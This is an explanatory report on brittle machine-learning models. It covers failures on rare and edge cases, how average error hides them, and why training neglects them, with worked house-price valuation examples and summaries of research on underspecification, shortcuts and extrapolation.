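# Brittle machine-learning models: failure on rare and edge cases, and what it costs in financial estimates

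## What it means for a model to be brittle

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A brittle model gives good answers on the kinds of input that are common among those examples and much worse answers on some of the rare kinds. Most of the literature on brittleness concerns systems that can injure people, such as self-driving cars and software that reads medical scans, but the problem also affects models that estimate amounts of money, such as house prices.

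### Learning from examples

Each example here is a past sale, which pairs a home's features (floor area, bedrooms, location and so on) with the price the buyer paid. A neural network, one common type of model, works as a long formula with many adjustable numbers. The training program runs the formula on the past sales, compares the results with the real prices, changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this many thousands of times. After training, the formula takes in the features of an unsold house and returns a price. An automated valuation model is a program that estimates property prices from data in this way, without a visit. Zillow, an American property website, publishes such estimates for 116 million homes.

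A formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the prices it learned from and still badly misprice a house it hasn't seen. So developers keep some sales back as a held-out test set, train on the rest, and then measure the error on the test set. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that developers almost always draw the test examples at random from the same pool as the training data. The test set therefore contains the same kinds of house in roughly the same proportions. A kind that makes up one in ten thousand training examples will make up about one in ten thousand test examples, if it appears at all.

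Developers then summarize thousands of errors as one figure, usually a mean or a median. From here on, "average error" refers to the mean, which is the sum of the errors divided by the number of houses. Every house counts equally, and overestimates and underestimates both count as positive. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025), which studies language models (the technology behind chatbots) as house appraisers, mainly uses a mean of this type, the mean absolute percentage error.

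In July 2025, Zillow reported a median error of 1.83% for its estimates of homes on the market and 7.01% for homes that were not. Half of the estimates in each group were closer to the sale price than that, and the median does not depend on how large the errors in the other half were. Zillow also reports that 98.83% of its estimates for homes on the market fell within 20% of the sale price, so about one in 85 did not. The median would be 1.83% whether those estimates were off by 25% or by 90%.

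### The definition and its formula

Call an input a common case if it is of a kind that is frequent in the data the model learned from, and a rare case if its kind is infrequent there. A model is brittle if its error is small on common cases and far larger on some rare ones. If p is the share of rare cases among the cases under test, then

average error = (1 − p) × error on common cases + p × error on rare cases

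The problem is that when p is small, the second term of the formula stays small almost regardless of how large the rare-case error is.

Imagine 10,000 homes, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual in some way, and two models that price all of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 9,900 ordinary homes | 3% | 3.4% |
| Error on 100 unusual homes | 40% | 3.4% |
| Average error | 3.37% | 3.4% |
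| Median error | 3% | 3.4% |

Model A's average is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 40%, or 3.37%. It wins on the average and wins more clearly on the median, and a developer who picked the model with the better score would pick it. On the unusual homes it is about twelve times worse than model B. (The ranking can change once errors count in proportion to the money at stake.)

When unusual homes are rarer, a good average can hide larger errors on them. If only ten of the 10,000 were unusual, model A could misprice those ten by 400%, valuing a $500,000 house at $2.5 million, and still have an average error just below model B's. A textbook chapter on safety from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) describes the same effect in general terms, noting that unusual cases seldom appear in test sets and barely affect overall accuracy.

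There is no agreed threshold for "far larger", and there are reasons to doubt that a sharp one exists. Lohn questions both parts of the view that a brittle component works well inside some bounds and breaks readily outside them. The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one picture in a hundred wrong even on pictures like those in their training data, which is a poor record by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. To test performance outside the bounds, Lohn degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways (including blur, noise, darkening and blocking out part of the picture) at ten strengths each, and ran five neural networks on the results. Some of the performance curves dropped suddenly, but many declined gradually.

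He also cites a speech-recognition system, Deep Speech 2, which got 5.15% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud and 22.89% wrong on speakers with Indian accents. Human listeners got 5.83% and 22.15% wrong on the same material. The system's error rate rose about 4.4-fold on the accented speech and people's rose about 3.8-fold, so most of the increase probably came from the difficulty of the recordings. But on real noisy recordings, the system got 21.59% of words wrong and people only 11.84%. Brittleness is therefore a matter of degree, best judged by comparing a model with what a competent estimator would have managed on the same case.

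Brittleness is better defined by the frequency of cases and the model's error on them than by whether they fall outside the range of the training data, because the second definition stops working when there are many features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new case as inside the range if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, roughly the region inside a skin stretched tightly around all the training points. The paper argues that once a dataset has more than about a hundred features, new cases almost never fall inside. Zillow describes its models as examining hundreds of data points per home. By this standard, practically every house is outside such a model's range, yet the model prices most houses well.

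In AI research, "brittle" also often means sensitive to small changes in the input. In *Brittlebench* (2026), rewording test questions without changing their meaning lowers language models' scores by up to about 21%. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) covers models that classify rows of data, such as loan applications, and measures how many groups of features have to go missing before a prediction flips. A model could have this fault and still be accurate on rare cases with complete data. Like this report, however, the paper starts from the problem that averages can look fine while failures are concentrated in high-confidence predictions. If a reviewer could check only a fifth of the predictions, the paper's method would catch 88.9% of the fragile confident ones, against 31.8% to 37.4% for scores derived from the model's own confidence. The researchers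 simulated the missing and noisy data that defined "fragile" in that test, so the exact figures may not carry over to real failures.

### Faults that resemble brittleness

A brittle model does well on the common cases that fill a test set but fails on rare ones, so it still scores well overall. This distinguishes brittleness from general inaccuracy and overfitting, which a held-out test set exposes. A model that misses every house price by 20% is generally inaccurate, while an overfitted model has in effect memorised its training sales and does badly on ordinary new ones. A model can be both overfitted and brittle. For example, it may memorise the three castles in its training data and misprice a fourth.

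Chance is harder to separate out, but brittleness should include only the error that a better estimator with the same information could have avoided. Suppose two bidders at an auction dislike each other and push the price of a plain terraced house 60% above what anyone expected. The case is rare and the error is huge, so the formula, read literally, counts it against the model, even though no one could have predicted that price. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, repeats the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

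The unavoidable part of the error can be large. *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (2025) reports an attempt to predict how far an artwork's price would land from the midpoint of the auction house's estimate, and most of that variation proved hard to forecast. A model that predicts it poorly may be about as good as the available information permits. But what counts as chance depends on the information the model has. One remedy, given as an example in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, is to record additional features. For instance, price differences caused by the condition of a roof look like noise until someone records that condition.

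*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the textbook description of epistemic uncertainty, as the uncertainty that more data removes, conflates two situations. In some cases more data of the same kind is enough, while in others no amount of it helps and a single observation from elsewhere settles the question. If every sale in the training data is of a house on land, a million more such sales would not show whether a mooring adds or subtracts value, but one houseboat sale would reveal a good deal. A large error on a houseboat is brittleness, since an appraiser who knew that market would have avoided it.

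Drift occurs when a model that was accurate when its developers trained it becomes inaccurate as the world changes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the case of Google's flu model. Google's researchers noticed in 2008 that searches for flu tracked the spread of the illness, and they built a model that was accurate at first. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. Google released few details, but people's search habits had apparently shifted, partly because of changes to Google's own product. The flu model failed on common cases, which a brittle model can keep getting right for years.

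The two faults occur together when a rare case becomes more common. If unusual homes grow from 1% to 5% of sales, model A's average error rises from 3.37% to 4.85%, though the model itself has not changed. "Rare" refers to the data the model learned from, so those homes remain rare cases until someone retrains it, and model A is as brittle as before. But the share p is now larger in use than it was in the test set, so the large errors on these homes, which the average used to hide, count for more. In the 10,000-home example, 109 unusual homes instead of 100 would be enough to put model B ahead.

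A model can fail as soon as conditions change. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone-racing system that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track a little, the human champions won easily. The altered track was out-of-distribution, meaning it came from a different population than the training data. This is the extreme case of rarity, in which the training data contain no examples at all.

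Lohn distinguishes brittleness from a model's weakness to deliberate attacks. The National Academies describe how researchers in 2018 put stickers on stop signs and got a vision model to read them as speed limits. CSET describes how hackers in 2013 posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. The Dow Jones index briefly lost $136 billion in value, possibly because trading programs took the report as reliable. Lohn compares this weakness to the fact that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, which nobody takes to mean that cars are brittle. He adds that snow does not change the way it falls in order to confuse a camera. A brittle model can fail without an adversary, for example when it is given an unusual house.

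### Silent failure

A brittle model typically fails silently, returning a wrong number that looks like any other output. For a houseboat, model A gives a price in the same format as for a terraced house, also to the nearest dollar. Whoever runs the model gets no sign of the failure, whereas a crash would have alerted them.

People who run large computer systems distinguish between loud and silent failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that deliver language models, describes "loud" failures as those that set off alarms, so engineers deal with them. Silent failures return a success status code and pass every routine health check even though the content is wrong, so they tend to persist. They also rarely appear in incident records because there is no means of noticing them, which makes it hard to say how common they are.

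Standard metrics do not necessarily reveal a model's failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) summarises a study by Pandey of seven kinds of failure in AI agents, which found that no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's outputs shrank 6.5-fold. A steady average can also hide problems in house-price formulas, though they are very different from AI agents.

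A company can also withhold a model's estimates. Zillow has data on more than 124 million homes and publishes estimates for 116 million. It withholds an estimate when the data fall short of its standard for accuracy, which leaves the owner without a figure but avoids giving them a misleading one.

A model can also make an error but give a warning with it, which falls between failing silently and refusing to give an estimate. Zillow, for example, shows each estimate with a range in which it expects the sale price to fall. Its example is an estimate of $260,503 with a range from $226,638 to $307,394, and it explains that a wider range may reflect unusual features of the home or a shortage of data. A model that misprices a houseboat by 40% is still brittle by the definition above, even if it attaches a very wide range, because the definition concerns the size of the error. But the error is no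 longer silent, which reduces the likely harm if somebody reads the range before acting on the estimate.

The warnings have to be right on the rare cases too, but the usual check on them is another average. The 2025 study of language models as appraisers counts ranges as valid if about 90% of true prices fall inside them. For the 10,000 homes, ranges that contained the true price for 91% of the ordinary homes and for none of the unusual ones would pass. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety researcher Koopman thinks that getting a driverless car to request help when it needs it is a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in just the situations their training left out.

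### Rare one by one, common together

An edge case is a rare case in which a feature, or a combination of features, lies at or beyond the limits of what the developers built the model to handle. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower convention, in which an edge case has one extreme value, such as very low visibility, while a corner case combines values that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a sudden stop ahead. The paper also reports that researchers use the terms interchangeably. The wider sense is the useful one for prices, because ordinary features can combine to make an unusual house. Neither six bedrooms nor a floor area of 70 square metres is unusual alone, but a house with both is very unusual. In insurance, *The Unfortunate Preponderance of Edge Cases*, published by Actuaries Digital,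 mentions the customer who wants the largest possible sum insured or a very large excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays). A pricing model that handles such extremes poorly may charge too little or too much.

Many homes can be unusual in some way even when each unusual value is rare, because a home has many features. Suppose a model uses 20 features, each unusual in 1% of homes, and that they are independent, meaning an unusual value in one doesn't change the chance of an unusual value in another. The chance that a home is normal in all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so about 18% of homes have at least one unusual feature. With 100 features, the figure is 63%. These figures leave out unusual combinations of ordinary values, and 20 features make 190 pairs.

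The calculation assumes that odd values occur independently, but large houses tend to have many bathrooms and large plots, so odd values tend to occur in the same homes. The share of unusual homes would be 1% if the odd values overlapped completely and 20% if they never overlapped, and the share in any real housing market lies somewhere between. A model will not fail on every home with one odd feature, so the 18% figure measures the opportunities for large errors and does not predict how often they will occur.

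According to Actuaries Digital, the US Air Force measured some 4,000 pilots in the 1950s, found that none was in the average range on every dimension, and began to build adjustable cockpits. In that account, every pilot had turned out to be an edge case. The original report, *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), is a little different. Daniels used ten measurements of 4,063 men that were useful in designing clothes, though he thought cockpit measurements would have given much the same result. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if the man fell in about the middle 30%. He then eliminated men one measurement at a time. Average height left 1,055, and adding average chest circumference left 302. The later steps left 143, 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 0.

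A man can fall outside the middle 30% by only a centimetre, so Daniels showed that nobody is typical in every respect, which is a weaker claim than that everybody is an edge case. His measurements were also correlated. If the first five had been independent, about six men would have passed all of them, based on the share who passed each one. In fact 28 did, because men of average height are more likely to have average arms and legs. Correlation between features would likewise lower the 18% for real houses.

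The number of different kinds of surprise matters as much as their combined frequency. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary driverless cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from one million miles to just 1.01 million.

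## Why training neglects rare cases

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. The loss on an example measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The average counts every example equally, so a rare group has little weight in training, just as it has little weight in the average error on a test set.

### What one in a thousand is worth

Suppose a model learns to price homes from 100,000 past sales, 100 of them houseboats, and its loss is the average percentage error. Partway through training, its error is 3% on ordinary homes and 40% on houseboats, so the loss is 0.999 × 3% + 0.001 × 40%, or 3.037%. Cutting the houseboat error to 3% would lower the loss to 3%. So would cutting the error on ordinary homes from 3% to 2.963%, a difference of $185 on a $500,000 house. A model that never learns to price houseboats ends up with a loss only about 1% higher than one that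 does.

Houseboats also rarely appear during training. The training program adjusts the formula after each small random batch of examples, and about 90% of batches of 100 sales contain no houseboat. The adjustments from those batches fit the formula only to ordinary homes. Because both groups share the same adjustable numbers, some of these adjustments may undo what the model learned from the last houseboat.

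Many models train on squared error, which penalises large misses more than proportionally. Houseboats would then contribute 0.001 × 40², or 1.6, to a total of about 10.6, which is 15% of the loss instead of 1.3%. This does push the model to learn about houseboats at first, but the effect shrinks as the errors fall. Once the error on houseboats is down to 10%, they account for about 1% of the total, though their error is still three times that of ordinary homes. Squared error also shifts the formula towards freak prices, like that of the terraced house whose bidders disliked each other.

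Average-loss training can do poorly on rare cases even when the training set contains the examples needed to do better. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. According to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), average-loss training gets only 57.3% of pictures right in the group where it does worst, while training that uses group labels to rebalance the same data reaches 85.8%.

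### Too few examples to learn from

Some types of case appear so rarely in the data that no weighting would help much. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models a dataset as a mixture of many types. Photographs of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and setting. In a long-tailed mixture, a few types are very common and a great many are very rare. He assumes that a model may be unable to predict well on a type until it has seen an example of it, which makes the types that appear exactly once in the training data important.

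With n training examples, a type that appears once may have a true frequency of around 1 in n, in which case it will probably turn up again. Or it may be a far rarer outlier that happened to get in. One example is not enough to tell which. A learner that ignores such examples loses accuracy on all the types that do come back, so a learner that aims for a near-optimal score has to fit the outliers as well. Feldman calls this memorisation, meaning that the model gives the right answer for an example only because that example was in its training data. A simplified version of his main result is

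excess error ≥ τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong

Excess error is how much worse the model does than the best possible learner, and τ₁ is the average true frequency of the types that appear exactly once.

His worked example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 types, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most frequent type is a tenth as common as the first, and so on). About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. On a task with ten equally common classes, a learner that fails to fit these one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

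Even the best possible learner gets about 15% of cases wrong, because some belong to types it has not seen. Under a rule of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next case is of an unseen type is roughly the share of the sample made up of cases whose type appears only once. That share is 17% here, and a guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, which gives an error rate of about 15%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same rule to derive a lower limit on how often language models make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that language models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in their training data.

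Feldman's theory is about classification, where one example of a species is usually enough to give the right label. Prices are noisier. If sales of similar houseboats scatter by about 10% around their typical value, a model that has seen one sale will typically misestimate that value by about 10%, even if it does everything right. With 100 sales, it could get within about 1%.

The theory has some experimental support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated how leaving out individual training pictures would change a network's answers, and found that memorised pictures significantly improved accuracy on test pictures that looked like them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features, which would be useful for a house with several oddities. However,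 the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far the formal results extend to more typical datasets.

### Shortcuts

A model can also get the common cases right by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer well in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn it around the lesions they judged cancerous.

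Suppose a house-price formula is trained on data in which every home with a boathouse stands on the same expensive lake. The formula may attach a high value to boathouses and so overprice a home with one on a neglected canal.

Training to minimise average loss encourages models to rely on shortcuts. If a shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of the training examples, only the other 5% train the model to use the real cause instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with planted shortcuts. When the shortcut was simple, such as background brightness or a watermark, the models relied on it almost exclusively, and their accuracy fell steeply on the minority groups where it did not work. Tuning the models by their accuracy on validation data did not prevent this, because the validation data contained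 the same shortcut.

### Underspecification

Training the same model twice on the same data produces two different models, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed sets both. The two models usually have almost the same error on the held-out test set, and the developer treats them as interchangeable.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that models that score about equally well on held-out data can behave very differently on other data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out score. These models are "risk-equivalent", where risk means the expected loss on data like the training data. The procedure can't use the held-out score to choose between them.

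One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that rate, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.3 a day with β = 0.5 and D = 5 days, and also with β = 0.35 and D = 20 days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but under the paper's standard model, the share of the population infected at the peak is about 23% in the first and 58% in the second. The paper's own two forecasts fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D at which the fitting began.

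Nobody can list every risk-equivalent version of a large model, so the researchers sampled them. They retrained each system many times, usually changing only the seed, and checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they ran the copies on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one particular behaviour. They looked at how widely the results varied, whether the held-out score predicted them, and whether the differences were systematic or noise. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations (s.d.) in percentage points.

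| System | Copies | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% correct, s.d. 0.1 | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, s.d. 2.4 |
| BiT, a larger pretrained image classifier | 30 | 86.2% correct, s.d. 0.1 | Very low-contrast photographs: 46.2% correct, s.d. 1.9 |
| BERT, a language model, judging how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of its answers with the share of women in each occupation: about 0.3 to 0.7 |
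| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

A developer could not have avoided the bad copies by picking the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary test data. For the image classifiers, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the damaged photographs was too weak to distinguish from zero. For BERT, the rank correlation between test accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 on sentences and 0.08 on pronouns.

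The two experiments closest to financial models used tabular data. In one, 15 versions of a hospital model predicted kidney injury from patients' records, with similar held-out scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients and at different times. The other experiment used linear formulas that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable as predictors, so the researchers made 1,000 formulas, each using a different selection of variants. All performed about equally well on British people, but their performance varied much more on people the paper labels "non-British", and the rank correlation between the two sets of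 scores was only 0.135. House-price formulas may well have the same weakness, because they also use features that can partly replace one another, such as floor area and number of rooms, but the paper did not test any.

Ten copies of a model that reads retinal scans varied more in their results on an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from skin-condition models is thinner. When the researchers compared ten of these models across four skin types, only one type showed more variation than random sampling would readily produce, and they called that analysis exploratory.

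### Misleading data and indecisive data

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, which is caused by misleading data. The ink marks are a structural case. They reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model needs the ink to get the best possible held-out score. Every copy would learn to use it, and removing the ink would lower held-out accuracy.

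A case is underspecified when the training data cannot distinguish a good rule from a shortcut. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives an example in which models learn to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. Models that use either rule score about 100% on test sentences of the same kind. On sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the rules give different answers, models that move the first auxiliary score about 0%.

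Retraining with new seeds helps to distinguish structural failures, which should appear in every copy, from failures caused by underspecification, which should vary between copies. When underspecification is the main problem, a developer should be able to rule out the bad models without losing held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found some support for this in the hospital data, where a model trained without the time stamps scored as well as the others.

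Rare groups are usually close to the underspecified case. The data contain some evidence about them, but learning it would improve a model's score only slightly. If a group makes up 0.1% of the test set, getting all of it right instead of all of it wrong adds 0.1 percentage points to accuracy. That is about one standard deviation of the differences between the ResNet-50 copies, which came from the seed alone. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

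### Whether more data or larger models solve the problem

Newer models have superseded those used in the 2020 experiments, but the benefit of more training data still depends on how many kinds of rare case there are. In Feldman's example with 50,000 types, ten times as many training examples would cut the share of new cases that belong to an unseen type from 17% to about 2.4%. With five million types and the same Zipf pattern, the share would fall only from about 42% to 28%. Koopman's second driverless car, which met 100,000 kinds of surprise, has the same difficulty.

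Making models larger may not improve their accuracy on rare cases. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match pictures with text. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, but only 0.05 with accuracy on UrbanCars in the group where accuracy was lowest. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which the background and a nearby object can both mislead a model about the type of car, as when a pickup truck appears on a city street next to a traffic light. In comparisons that changed only the size, larger models gained 2.6% on ImageNet on average and lost 4.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars. Losses and gains on UrbanCars were almost equally frequent, so the safer reading is that size made no reliable difference. The largest model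 tested had 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than today's leading systems.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection, since models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But those averages cover different sets of models, and another comparison in the study showed no gain. Models trained on about a billion examples averaged 62.0% on the worst group whether or not the data was filtered, even though filtering raised accuracy on ImageNet from 54.0% to 77.3%.

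Pretraining a model on a large general dataset before training it further on a specific task (fine-tuning) does not remove the variation between random seeds. BiT, pretrained on 300 million images, handled damaged photographs much better than ResNet-50, but its copies still varied. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied this variation using an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They pretrained 278 small models, identical except for their seeds, on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using only examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside.

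The models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on test questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models did well on unmixed questions whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Choosing models by pretraining loss didn't help much either, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on mixed questions. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. If that holds for commercial models, companies that build on the same pretrained model will tend to inherit the same weaknesses. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their results extend to larger models, though ten public versions of Pythia, a small language model, also differed after fine-tuning, with accuracy from 30% to 54% on questions that combined two facts.

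*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It compared 50 pretraining runs of Pythia models at five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that average accuracy was largely consistent across random seeds, with only two outlying runs. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The consistent average is reassuring to an outsider, but the moderate agreement matters more to the owner of a particular house, who gets one answer from one copy of the model.

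Another reason for optimism is that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this pattern can come from lumping different kinds of case together. Some standard out-of-distribution test sets contained subsets, sometimes more than half of the set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For example, Jarvis reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets where the pattern breaks, so their results show that such groups exist and can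 be large, but a group chosen for other reasons would show the effect less often.

Adding examples of the failures to the training data does help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that handle both pictures and text on cases where shortcuts give the wrong answer. As the training included more kinds of shortcut, both models improved even on kinds it had left out, but they became less accurate on ordinary pictures. D'Amour and colleagues expected developers to avoid this trade-off when underspecification is the main problem. The shortcuts had probably been helping the models on ordinary pictures, which would make these failures at least partly structural.

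## What models predict beyond the range of their data

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs or outputs beyond the range of the training data. Pricing almost any home is extrapolation by the convex-hull standard, but the clearer cases are homes with a feature or true price larger or smaller than any in the training data. The model has no training examples in that range, so its output depends largely on how its type of model extends the learned pattern, which varies greatly between types.

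### Tree models

A decision tree prices a home with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the floor area is above 150 square metres. The tests sort homes into groups called leaves, and the tree returns the average price of the training homes in the leaf, so a graph of predicted price against floor area looks like a staircase. A random forest averages many such trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that a forest's prediction is therefore always a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. The paper's example is a forecast of corn yields in which some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data.

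Suppose a tree learns from homes that sold for up to $2 million, and its most expensive leaf holds 20 sales with an average price of $1.8 million. A mansion worth $9 million lands in that leaf, and the tree returns $1.8 million, which is 80% too low. Even if the leaf held only the $2 million sale, the estimate would be 78% too low. The tree would also return $1.8 million for a $3 million home and for one that really is worth $1.8 million, so its output can't distinguish the three. More sales below $2 million wouldn't help, and a mistake this rare would barely change the average error.

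Gradient boosting is commonly used to predict prices. Each new tree predicts the error left by the earlier trees, and the model adds up all their outputs. Because it adds instead of averaging, its predictions can fall outside the training range. James, a user of the SAS statistics software, reported on the company's forum that boosted trees gave him negative predictions for a quantity that was usually zero or close to it. Predictions can also be too high. If small inland homes sell for $1 million, and small lakefront homes and large inland homes for $1.5 million each, boosting can learn to add $0.5 million for size and $0.5 million for the lake. It would then price a large lakefront home at $2 million, above every sale in the data. Boosted predictions still have an upper limit, though. If the largest training home has 400 square metres, no split separates a home of 600 from one of 1,500,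 so the extra floor area adds nothing to the predicted price.

The same thing happens in simulations. freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) fitted four kinds of model to an artificial dataset with two columns, and only the random forest and the boosted trees failed visibly beyond the data. In the experiments of *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest did worst of four methods in every scenario where the test inputs went well past the training range. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes one repair, which is to put a sloping line in each leaf instead of a constant. The model would then predict a higher price for the mansion, but that price could still be wrong.

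The assessor's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, uses LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, to value homes for property tax. In *Fair Property Tax*, Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the office's workflow, trained it on 344,607 sales and tested it on 38,290 later ones. LightGBM's estimates were off by $75,655 on average, compared with $90,092 for a linear formula. But the median estimate was 15% above the sale price in the least valuable tenth of homes, and 4% to 9% below it in each of the other nine tenths. Owners of the least valuable homes would therefore pay more than their share of the tax.

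Some of this pattern is unavoidable. Even a perfect estimate will look too high for a home that happens to sell cheaply. The researchers show that the best possible squared-error model has the same slant whenever the features leave some of the price unexplained. They reduced this effect by sorting homes on a blend of sale price and estimate. The linear formula was still less slanted than LightGBM, but it also processed the features differently, so the type of model may not fully explain the difference.

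Acevedo Villena and colleagues then gave more weight in training to sales with unusually low or high prices, which directly counters the small weight that average-loss training gives to rare cases. This roughly halved one standard measure of the slant and raised the error on the log scale by 3.1%. It can't help with the $9 million mansion, since there is no comparable sale to weight.

### Neural networks

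Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A network of ReLUs computes a surface made of flat pieces, with creases where units switch on or off. It approximates a curve with many short straight segments. The number of creases is finite, so far enough out in any direction there are no more creases and the last flat piece continues forever.

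Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a sharper result about how soon this happens. Start at the point where every feature is zero and move away in a fixed direction v. After a distance t, measure how much the network's output f changes over a further step of length h:

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → a constant that depends on v, as t grows

The difference from that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In words, the network becomes a straight line in every direction. The proof covers networks with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths did the same in experiments, almost as soon as they left the data. A straight line fitted to their outputs there had an R² above 0.99. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.)

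The straight line can be a good guess or a terrible one. Suppose the largest training home has 400 square metres and sold for $2 million, and prices near that size rise by $4,000 per square metre. For a $9 million mansion of 1,500 square metres, a network that continues the line gives $6.4 million, which is 29% too low but much better than the tree. But developers often train on the logarithm of the price, as Cook County does. The network then continues a straight line in log price, so each extra square metre multiplies the price by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The same slope at 400 square metres is 0.2 per 100 square metres on the log scale, so the extra 1,100 square metres multiply the $2 million by e^2.2, or about nine. The estimate is $18 million, twice the real value. The two networks agree near 400 square metres, so the test set gives little reason to prefer either,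 which is another example of underspecification.

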